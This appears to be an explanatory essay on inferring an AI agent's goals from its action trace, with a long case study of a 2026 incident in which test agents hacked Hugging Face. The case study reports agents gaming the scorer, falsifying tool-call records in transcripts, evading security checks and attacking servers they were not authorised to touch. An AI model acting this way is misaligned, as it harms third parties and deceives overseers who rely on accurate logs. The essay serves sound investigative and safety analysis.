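# Reading intent from the efficiency and oddity of an agent's action trace

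## What an action trace is and whose goal it might serve

An AI agent is a system in which a language model reasons, plans and selects actions, and tools such as a web browser or a database connection carry them out. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys and instructs it. Agents sometimes do things their operators did not expect, and an investigator then has to work out why. The main evidence is usually the agent's action trace, the time-ordered record of its actions and what it observed after each one.

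Here is a short invented one. A company tells its agent to compile the monthly sales summary, and the agent does the following:

1. It lists the tables in the company database and finds eleven, among them "orders", "products" and "customer contacts".
2. It reads the month's rows from "orders".
3. It opens "customer contacts", which holds names, email addresses and telephone numbers.
4. It adds up the orders by product.
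5. It saves the summary in a shared folder and stops.

The summary is correct. But it contains no customer details and the arithmetic didn't require any, so it's unclear why the agent opened the contacts.

Some notation helps. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the full record of a run of T steps as

τ = (o₀, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (r_T, a_T, o_T))

where o₀ is what the agent observes at the start, each a is an action, each o is the observation that comes back (a page, a screenshot, a tool's response), and each r is the agent's recorded reasoning, if there is any. That reasoning is the chain of thought, the text a language model writes before it acts. An investigator should keep it apart from the rest. It may give the true reason for an action, but a model can also write down a reason that had no influence on what it did. "Action trace" is therefore best reserved for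 the actions and observations alone.

### Four explanations of the extra step

The most ordinary explanation is that the operator asked for it. Companies give agents standing instructions as well as daily requests, and one of these instructions might tell the agent to check orders against the customer list. An investigator who has only the morning's request won't know why the agent ran the check. Collections of agent mishaps tend to omit such cases. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, and excluded every report in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

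The actions may also serve someone else's goal. A third party can plant an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and another agent on the same system can pass on a request in much the same way. Zhong and colleagues count planted instructions as a cause in 21 of their reports. These instructions were in project files, web pages and posts on the code-hosting site GitHub, and they could lead an agent to leak secrets or give an attacker lasting access to the machine.

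Another possibility is that the agent has a goal of its own, which it keeps pursuing when nobody is currently instructing it to. Training could create such a goal. Suppose a scorer, the automatic program that grades an agent's attempts at test tasks, gave higher marks to reports that drew on more data. The agent might have learned to collect data to get higher marks, and might keep collecting it in a company that has no scorer.

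Finally, the agent may have misread the task or lacked the skill for it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives some simple examples. A user wants to request $30, and the agent picks the tool that sends money. An agent may also pick the right tool but fill in details the user never gave, or guess what an unclear request means and pay someone's overdue tickets when nobody had told it to pay anything. The sales agent might likewise have assumed that a sales summary includes a list of the best customers, and later dropped the idea.

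Of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 130 involve a wrong action by the model and 21 involve planted instructions (the counts can overlap). This favours a blunder as the first guess, before anyone looks closely at the trace. But these are harms that somebody noticed and wrote up, and a planted instruction works best when nobody notices, so the counts may understate planted instructions. They also don't show how often an agent pursues a goal of its own. The largest group of wrong actions, 76 reports labelled "wrong goal", includes an agent that deleted files when the user wanted them archived, and agents that rewrote a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program. The label doesn't separate the deletion, which looks like a blunder, from the rewritten tests, which are what one would expect from an agent that had learned in training to get tests to pass.

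The rest of the trace can do more. Each explanation gives an investigator something different to look for.

| Explanation | Extra steps | Channels | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator asked | They match an instruction somewhere in the operator's files | Those the operator provided | When everything the operator asked for is complete |
| A planted instruction or another agent asked | They begin after the agent has read the text that carries the request | Whichever the request names, often one that leads outside the company | After the requested act, with the operator's task finished or abandoned |
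| Own goal | They recur across unrelated tasks, and change form when something blocks them | Whichever reach the aim, including unwatched ones if discovery would defeat it | When the aim is met, even if the operator's task is not |
| Misreading or lack of skill | They fit a neighbouring task, or no task; some are repeats | Ordinary tools, wrongly used | Too early, with a mistaken report of success, or late, after going in circles |

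These expectations overlap a good deal. An agent following a planted instruction, for instance, often still does its real work. In the experiments in *No More, No Less* (2026), agents working at a command line came across cues, which helped with the user's task, and distractors, which were unrelated to it. The agents acted on both in a substantial fraction of runs. A correct sales summary is therefore weak evidence that nobody tampered with the agent.

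Odd channels can also mislead by making ordinary work look suspicious. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that were refused when they tried to open a file with the built-in tool, and then read the same file with a typed command. An agent might do this just to finish the job its operator set, even though it looks furtive. Another agent, whose user wanted it to find a file in one project, searched the user's entire home directory, which the study classes as a misjudgement of scope.

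Agents sometimes reveal their mistakes by correcting them. Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents using computers and websites, and the agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In one pattern the researchers describe, an agent already has the facts it needs to choose between two products but keeps switching between their pages before choosing. A step that the agent soon reverses is probably an error. An investigator can infer much less from the lack of a reversal, since the agents left nearly half of their errors uncorrected.

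### What makes a goal the agent's own

A model's "own goal" here means a goal it pursues whether or not anyone is currently asking for it. An investigator can test for this by changing the instruction and seeing whether the goal persists. The phrase doesn't distinguish goals by origin, since training gives a model all its goals, including the goal of following instructions.

To find out whose goal the sales agent is serving, an investigator can give it a stock count instead of a sales summary. If it opens the customer contacts again, and nothing it can read contains a request for them, it is more likely to be pursuing a goal of its own. If it opens them only on days when it has read a certain supplier's web page, the page is a more likely source of the goal. If it opens them only for sales summaries, it has probably misunderstood what a sales summary is. The investigator also has to remove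 the operator's standing instructions, because otherwise an instruction that applies to every task will look like the agent's own goal.

An agent with a goal adjusts its actions to circumstances. If one route to the goal is blocked, the agent takes another, and if the outcome is supplied by other means, it stops. Persistence alone is not quite enough, because an agent might open every table in every database out of a habit it picked up in training, and it would be a stretch to call that a goal.

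*The Shadow Self* (2026) studies misalignment, meaning risky behaviour that comes from an agent's own decisions, and distinguishes it from misuse and malfunction. Its evaluation assumes a reliable agent and harmless input. Someone reading a real trace has to establish both, by checking that the agent could do the task and by looking for planted text.

The video game CoinRun provides a cleaner example of training giving an agent an unintended aim. The player must reach a coin, which by default lies at the far right of the level. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent that learned the game this way. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, although its designers had meant it to seek coins. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did go for the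 coin.

An agent's own goals can also be benign. Ward and colleagues, posing as a user who feared a heart attack, asked GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Most operators would welcome the goal of getting people to a doctor, but nothing in the conversation had instructed GPT-4 to pursue it, so it counts as an own goal under the working definition.

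### Aims, means and side effects

The aspirin trial relies on a particular account of intention. According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome of its action if, were some other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, that other action would be just as good for the agent. Their formal version compares the agent's actual policy π (its rule for choosing actions) with an alternative π′. Leaving out some detail about chance, the agent intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some available π′,

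E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held as π would have made it]

and no smaller set would do in place of Y. U is the agent's utility, a number for how well things go by its lights, and E is the value it expects. If the alternative becomes as good once Y is secure, then securing Y was the reason for choosing π. The requirement that Y be as small as possible keeps out outcomes that merely came along.

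In their first example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were given the money, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect, even though he knew it would burn.

An agent's means to its goal also count as intended. In another example, a robot's job is to fetch coffee, and to do so it must obtain beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. If the robot achieves its goal, it intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step whose result was going to happen anyway. The resistance would rightly alarm an investigator, but the robot's final aim is still the operator's goal of getting coffee.

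Step 3, opening the contacts table, could have been a means, a side effect or the goal itself. It was a means if the agent was checking whether one customer's order had gone in twice under two spellings of a name. In that case, the agent should leave the contacts alone if the company cleans the order list beforehand. It was a side effect if the database software loads the contacts whenever anyone queries the orders. Loading the table in advance would then make no difference to what the agent does. The worrying possibility is that the agent wanted the contacts themselves. Cleaning the order list would then change nothing, and the agent would skip the step only if it already had the contacts from somewhere else.

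What an agent intends depends partly on what it believes. Ward and colleagues borrow a story about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, an agent that opens "customer contacts" because it believes the table holds sales figures does not intend to open a table of contacts.

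Nobody can directly observe an agent's beliefs and utilities, so the same paper offers a behavioural version of the test, which is to fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. The authors prove that this version agrees with the original definition if the agent always acts optimally, however its surroundings change, and switches policy only for a strict gain. Real agents don't meet these conditions, and this caused a problem in one of the trials. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

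Ward and colleagues consider that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions for what they were until the word "C-4" appeared, or that the word may have tipped the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either way, the extra sentence both fixed an outcome and gave the model new information. An investigator who tells the sales agent that "the contacts have already been exported" would be making the same mistake.

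Sometimes a single trace doesn't provide enough evidence for a verdict. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a procedure that scores how intentional the behaviour looks and how much agency the agent had. If the agency score is too low, or the intention score falls in a middle band, the procedure generates similar scenarios and scores those too, until there is enough evidence or it reaches a preset limit.

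### Why efficiency is evidence of a goal

Step 3 stands out only because the agent could have written the summary in fewer steps. Anyone who finds that suspicious is already assuming that agents pursue their goals efficiently, and that assumption needs support.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people predict alarm clocks. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and predicts that it will act to further its goals given its beliefs. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs. An investigator can use the strategy without accepting this claim, since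 "the agent was after the contacts" can mean that this goal predicts the trace better than rival goals do.

Dennett's default is also to attribute to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, so anyone who attributes a false belief or a strange desire to it needs to explain how that arose. Anyone who claims that the sales agent misread something should therefore identify what could have misled it, and anyone who claims that it had a goal of its own should give some account of the training that produced that goal.

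Psychologists have found that infants expect agents to act efficiently. Liu and Spelke (2017) tested this in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (Chuey, Asaba and colleagues, 2021) gives the full figures. Twenty six-month-olds watched films of an agent leaping over a tall barrier. The barrier's height varied a little, and the leap always matched it. Once the infants' attention had dropped, or after fourteen films, the experimenters substituted a lower barrier. The agent then either leapt as high as before, which was now wasteful, or made a new, lower jump that just cleared the barrier. The infants looked longer at the wasteful leap, for 16.25 seconds on average against 11.35, whereas they should have looked longer at the low jump if they cared only about novelty. An online repeat with 27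 infants aged six to thirteen months gave 19.68 seconds against 14.08.

The design goes back to *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) describes a control group from this line of experiments, in which infants saw a shape follow the same curved path with no obstacle in its way. Afterwards, they looked equally long at a curved and a straight approach. The detour without an obstacle had apparently left them unsure what the goal was, or whether there was one, and an investigator looking at step 3 is similarly unsure.

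*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that researchers still dispute what drives infants' longer looking. Even on the most generous reading, the experiments suggest only that people, from a very early age, expect agents to act efficiently. They don't show that a language-model agent will do so.

The expectation is still useful. As the psychologists Csibra and Gergely explain in *Teleological understanding of actions*, it lets an observer predict how an agent will adapt when its surroundings change, and infer a goal before the agent has reached it. It also lets an observer infer obstacles from an agent's actions. One-year-olds who see an agent jump on its way to a goal infer a barrier even when the place where it would stand is hidden. An unexplained detour in a trace may likewise point to an obstacle that the investigator cannot see, such as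 a permission the agent lacked.

Judging efficiency requires some idea of how much effort an action takes the agent, and observers get this wrong. Csibra and Gergely report that infants who do not yet know what human bodies can do may expect a person to perform an impossible movement because it looks shortest. Investigators face a similar problem with software. A clerk who walks across the office to open an irrelevant filing cabinet probably has a reason, but a software agent can open an irrelevant database table with almost no effort and may do so for hardly any reason.

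The assumption of rationality therefore has to be loose. Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. Baker and colleagues call the reasoning "inverse planning" because it runs from actions back to the goal that would make them a sensible plan. They allow that agents often only approximate the best course and sometimes do something unexpected, so in their formula a wasteful step makes a goal less probable without ruling it out. They also warn that many combinations of belief and desire will usually fit the same behaviour.

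## The motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI first explained that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Five weeks later, outside investigators concluded that most of them were instead looking for information about how the test was scored. Both explanations fit the break-in itself, but they can be told apart by evidence about what the agents already had and what they believed.

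### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a reported software vulnerability into a working attack (Willison, 2026). Each task gives the agent a target program and names the vulnerability it must use. The agent proves that it got in by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone and without internet access.

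*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach. Others found the request and replied, and the agents came to use the store as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

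On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents exploited flaws in the company's software to read private data, then ran their own commands on its servers and spread through its systems. About 700 agents took part. The attack faded on July 12 after many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later.

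Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model was behind them. Its later reconstruction, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. It records what the intruders did on Hugging Face's servers, but not their instructions or anything they had found out before they arrived.

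### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and had gone into its production database to get them. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported the same motive and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

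At first, it was reasonable to think that the agents probably wanted the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face hosts datasets that might contain those answers, and the agents targeted the datasets.

Within hours of the first message on the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any of their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, confirms that most of the agents got the correct flag by cheating, and that many were still attacking Hugging Face days later. Ward and colleagues' test of intention applies almost directly here. Getting the flag can't have been these agents' reason for continuing, because they already had it.

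The agents held back because of what they believed about the scorer. Some of them had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, which describe one check that the flag is correct and another that the agent obtained it through the intended vulnerability. They concluded that a second grader would read their transcripts (the full records of their actions and reasoning) and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag illegitimately. They thought they would have to fool this grader to pass, and that they needed to know how it worked to do so. They thought Hugging Face might have the grader's code, or records of earlier runs that would show how it worked.

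The belief was false, because OpenAI's own version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. OpenAI says they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

The attack therefore looks fairly sensible given the scorer the agents imagined, though it looks extremely wasteful given the one OpenAI used. An investigator who knew only about the real scorer might have given up on finding a goal, or settled on theft for lack of a better explanation. Dennett requires anyone who attributes a false belief to explain where it came from, which is easy here because the agents got theirs from a published paper and its code.

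Wijk and colleagues have further evidence for their reading. Between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the board went into three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with transcripts and logs, and tampering with the grading. The attack grew out of this work. One agent that had organised much of it also sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the target programs. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which is how an agent should behave if the attack was only a means. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.)

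The agents' chains of thought support the same conclusion. Such reasoning can mislead, and these agents had a motive to deceive whoever graded them. But they seem to have assumed that the grader would look at their actions and ignore their reasoning. They wrote openly about cheating, and a search of the transcripts found no agents planning to manipulate their own chain of thought. That removes one reason to distrust what they wrote, though it doesn't prove that they acted for the reasons they gave.

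OpenAI has not entirely abandoned the first reading. In its technical report, also published on August 26, it still describes the models' actions against Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal the solution to a task. Part of the disagreement may be over the word "solution", which could mean either a flag or a worked attack that uses the intended vulnerability. An agent that had only the flag might well want to copy someone else's attack. The first reading can therefore explain some agents' behavior, but not that of agents that were confident their task was impossible, because they had no reason to expect that anyone had solved it. It also explains little about the poisoned agents, which believed that even a legitimate-looking capture would now come too late.

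### The motives of a hundred agents

Wijk and colleagues also tried to count the agents' motives. They had AI analysts read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on July 11, the hour when the most agents joined, and tag each reason the agents expressed. An agent could receive several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
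| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The first two rows barely differ. Nearly every agent expressed an interest in the scorer, and nearly every agent expressed one in solutions or records, so the tags alone aren't enough to decide between the two readings. The analysts also picked a primary motive for each agent. For about 60%, it was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30%, it was to get solutions or other agents' records.

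Even this split is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail, and the AI analysts made errors elsewhere in the investigation. They add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated them. Some of the 30% may therefore belong with the 60%.

The hour examined also matters, because an agent that joins an attack already under way may have different reasons from the one that started it. By 8 a.m. on July 11, news that the break-in had worked was already on the board, and hundreds of agents were changing course. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have begun two days earlier with the agent that founded the board. That agent had noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar test, and thought the dataset might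 contain something useful.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help, and vaguely hoped to find "something useful" to share. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that other agents' hidden logs might contain new ideas even if all of those agents had failed. Tagging such a vague hope as a definite aim makes the agents look more single-minded than they were.

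For these reasons, the counts are weaker evidence than the sequence of events. The agents had their flags before they attacked, and they spent the days in between trying to deceive a grader. Those facts would support the August reading even if nobody had tagged any transcripts.

### Whose goal the attack served

OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. It told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents understood these instructions. In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged the behaviour was unintended, and found no agent that had decided hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

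That rules out a misreading of the instructions. The agents did misjudge the scorer, and without that mistake most of them would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. But they would presumably still have cheated by submitting the flags they had worked out. The mistake explains why the cheating was so elaborate, but not why they were willing to cheat.

The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI, their operator, had set them, and in that sense their aim came from the operator. Often they could not pass honestly. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents could have reported that a task was impossible and stopped, but few did. One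 summed up its position as "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The incident alone can't show whether passing was a goal of the agents' own. They were under instruction to capture a flag at the time, and they might not have cared about a scorer's verdict otherwise.

The agents' training gives some reason to suspect their motives. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model that drove the attack and found that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on, as did probing of the surrounding systems. A model trained this way could well have learned to pursue the passing grade instead of the work it was supposed to measure.

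When OpenAI later gave agents the software and standing instructions that it uses in its products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by as much as a hundredfold. This shows that the agents' methods depended heavily on their circumstances. It is weaker evidence about their aim, since an agent may want to pass just as much while staying within bounds.

A quarter of the 100 tagged agents joined at least partly because a peer assigned them a job or the group had divided up the labour. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single organiser. These messages worked rather like planted instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation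 and went ahead.

The comparison with planted instructions is imperfect because the peers were mostly copies of the same model, stuck on similar tasks and worried about the same grader, rather than outsiders with their own scheme. When they followed one another, they usually advanced an aim they already shared. An investigator who looked at only one agent and found a peer's order just before a suspicious action might still conclude that somebody had hijacked it.

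Helping peers was more plausibly a goal of the agents' own than passing was. Agents gave away discoveries that brought them no benefit, and a few sacrificed their own runs for the others. According to the investigators' paraphrase, one agent noted that the task did not instruct the agents to help each other. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that the habit carried over to settings without the tool. But other agents on the board were constantly asking for help, so the agents that helped may have been responding to those requests.

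Some agents read the board and refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), although the same agent had found the Hugging Face credentials and made it possible to enter the company's servers. Any conclusion about "the agents" therefore applies only to most of them. Most attacked to pass a test that their operator had set, using methods that the operator had forbidden and that their peers often chose.

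### Checking the record first

Inferring the agents' motives from their actions requires a good enough record of those actions, and for a while the record was not good enough. An investigator has to establish what the agents were told, what is missing from the record and what somebody has altered.

The agents' instructions are strong evidence of their motives. If OpenAI had told its agents to pass by any means, the attack would have been a form of obedience. The agents also received instructions from one another, which were much harder to interpret because they wrote in a dense shorthand. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, for a stage in some large project, but it was the name an agent had given itself. They could correct such errors only by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

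The investigators' transcripts initially had large gaps. By the end of their first visit to OpenAI, on July 31, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit they drew a random sample of messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and only three of those came from agents whose transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. Because of how OpenAI selected the transcripts, they also overrepresent the break-in relative to the days of work on the scorer that led up to it, so a reader could easily infer the wrong motive.

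For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators again sampled 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of six more. They estimate that they now had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that these included a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Most transcripts still lacked small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had sometimes reset to an earlier state, erasing the most recent activity.

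The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent saw a clock. The median error in tests was about 12 seconds, but estimates could be off by hours where clock readings were scarce. The estimates are accurate enough to show that the agents had their flags days before the attack, though they may not be accurate enough to show which of two agents had an idea first.

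The third visit also revealed that agents had falsified parts of the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls (an agent's commands or other uses of tools) that did not happen as recorded. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Later versions of the technique let an agent appear to run one command while running another.

Every falsified call that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious experiment. Their search missed some that they found by other means, so the true share is probably higher, and they can't rule out subtler cases. They saw no agent succeed in editing what was already in the transcript. The steps agents took to set up the deception also remained visible, so an investigator can often tell where a transcript stops being trustworthy.

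OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues say that the altered outputs appear in the transcripts they received. Both statements might be true if they concern different logs, but neither party explains whether they do, and an investigator shouldn't accept OpenAI's more reassuring statement without checking it.

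The falsification probably only slightly weakens the conclusion about motive, which is based on hundreds of agents and on messages stored separately from their transcripts. It could invalidate a conclusion about a single agent, so anyone drawing one would want a second record from a different source, such as Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

The agents' tampering was weaker evidence of hostility towards the operator than it appears. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and very rarely reasoned about deceiving people. But they did evade security checks and gave innocent descriptions to malicious files they placed on Hugging Face. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did.

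### What the investigators were not allowed to examine

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The formal scope began on June 26, but almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators answered seven agreed questions, which did not cover three topics from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

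Critics objected that this left out too much, since agents had been using improvised message boards since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems up to July 19. The objection is strong if the question is whether the agents had goals of their own, because such goals should appear across unrelated tasks. OpenAI describes a few cases from the earlier period. In May, an agent whose spreadsheet task needed files from the internet tried to break out to fetch them, and another, missing a protein database, left a note asking other agents to upload it. Neither was taking a cybersecurity test. With more cases like these, outside investigators could have examined whether the agents used forbidden means whenever a task was blocked.

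Other critics said that the investigation was not independent at all. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and provided roughly $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. It would also decide whether to invite investigators back after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they state that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that the fear of discouraging companies from allowing such investigations influenced some of their judgement calls. That fear gave them a reason to be lenient, but it is hard to see how it would have produced their finding about motive, since plotting to deceive a scorer is no more flattering to OpenAI's models than stealing answers.

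OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice and giving them far more data each time. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own technical report for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning, although the accompanying blog post quotes some. Without such quotes, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's description of what the agents wanted.

The most serious limit on the investigation was the lack of access to the model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted this unreleased research model, and even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not question the model or give it a new task. Nobody could test, for example, whether an agent that knew the scorer checked only the flag would have submitted its flag without attacking Hugging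 Face.

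## Scoring a path against each possible goal

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack weighed rival motives by reading transcripts and arguing about them. Inverse planning does part of this by calculation. An investigator lists the goals the agent might have had, works out how an agent with each goal would probably behave, and compares these predictions with what the agent did. The result is a probability for each goal. It depends heavily on the investigator's choices, but the calculation at least makes those choices explicit and shows how much a detour like the sales agent's should count.

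### From goals to actions and back

The calculation begins with a prior, the probability the investigator gives each goal before looking at the actions. If the agent has worked without trouble for a year, the investigator might give the operator's task 99% and all other goals combined 1%.

The investigator then needs to predict actions from goals. Suppose every action has a cost, such as one unit per step, and the costs end when the agent reaches its goal. For a goal g, the value of taking action a in situation s, written Q_g(s, a), is minus the total cost of reaching g by the cheapest route that starts with a. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. Real agents sometimes don't, so the model only makes better actions more probable:

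P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in that situation, and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a route of four steps or one of six. At β = 0 it picks at random. At β = 1 it takes the shorter route with probability 0.88, and at β = 2 with probability 0.98. Only the difference in length matters, so routes of 104 and 106 steps would give the same probabilities.

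The probability of a whole path is the product over its steps:

P(a₁, …, a_T | g) = P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

This number is the likelihood of the goal. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior P(g) to give the posterior, the probability of the goal after seeing the path:

P(g | path) = P(path | g) P(g) / Σ P(path | g′) P(g′)

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list.

Small preferences add up quickly under this rule. Suppose turning left at a fork saves two steps for an agent with goal L and adds two for an agent with goal R. At β = 1, each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of L by about 7.4. If the probability of L starts at 1%, it rises to 7% after one left turn, 36% after two and 80% after three.

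The multiplication assumes that the agent makes a fresh choice at every step. If a single misunderstanding caused all three turns, together they are little more evidence than one turn would be, and 80% is far too high. Models of planning mistakes are meant to correct for this.

### How people read paths through a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. The researchers described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. They paused each of 99 clips partway through and asked how likely each goal was. The model's penalty was 1 for a straight move and √2 for a diagonal move.

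In some clips the wall was solid, and in others it had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went round a solid wall, participants thought A and B about equally likely, since the dot was on the shortest path to both. When it took the same path past a gap, they thought B much less likely, because it had passed up the shortcut. An investigator likewise can't tell how wasteful a step was without knowing what else the agent could have done.

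The researchers compared four accounts of how people might infer an agent's goal. The first assumes that the agent has a single fixed goal, the second that its goal can change along the way, and the third that it may visit a subgoal before its final goal. The fourth and simplest ignores the history and assumes that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants saw up to four complete paths and predicted the agent's route from a new starting place. The figures below are correlations between each account's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

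| Account | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule does surprisingly well, mainly because all four accounts agree on most of the clips. It fails when the recent moves are ambiguous and the earlier ones are not. In one clip, the dot had gone around a wall with a gap in it, and its latest moves fit goals A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the earlier detour, whereas the rule made them almost equally likely. Someone who reads only the last few steps before an incident risks making the same error.

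The fixed-goal account can explain a detour only as noise, because it allows neither changes of goal nor subgoals. In the first experiment, it therefore fitted people's judgements best at β = 0.5, while the other three accounts needed values of 2 or 2.5. An investigator whose list of goals is too short will similarly tend to conclude that the agent is erratic.

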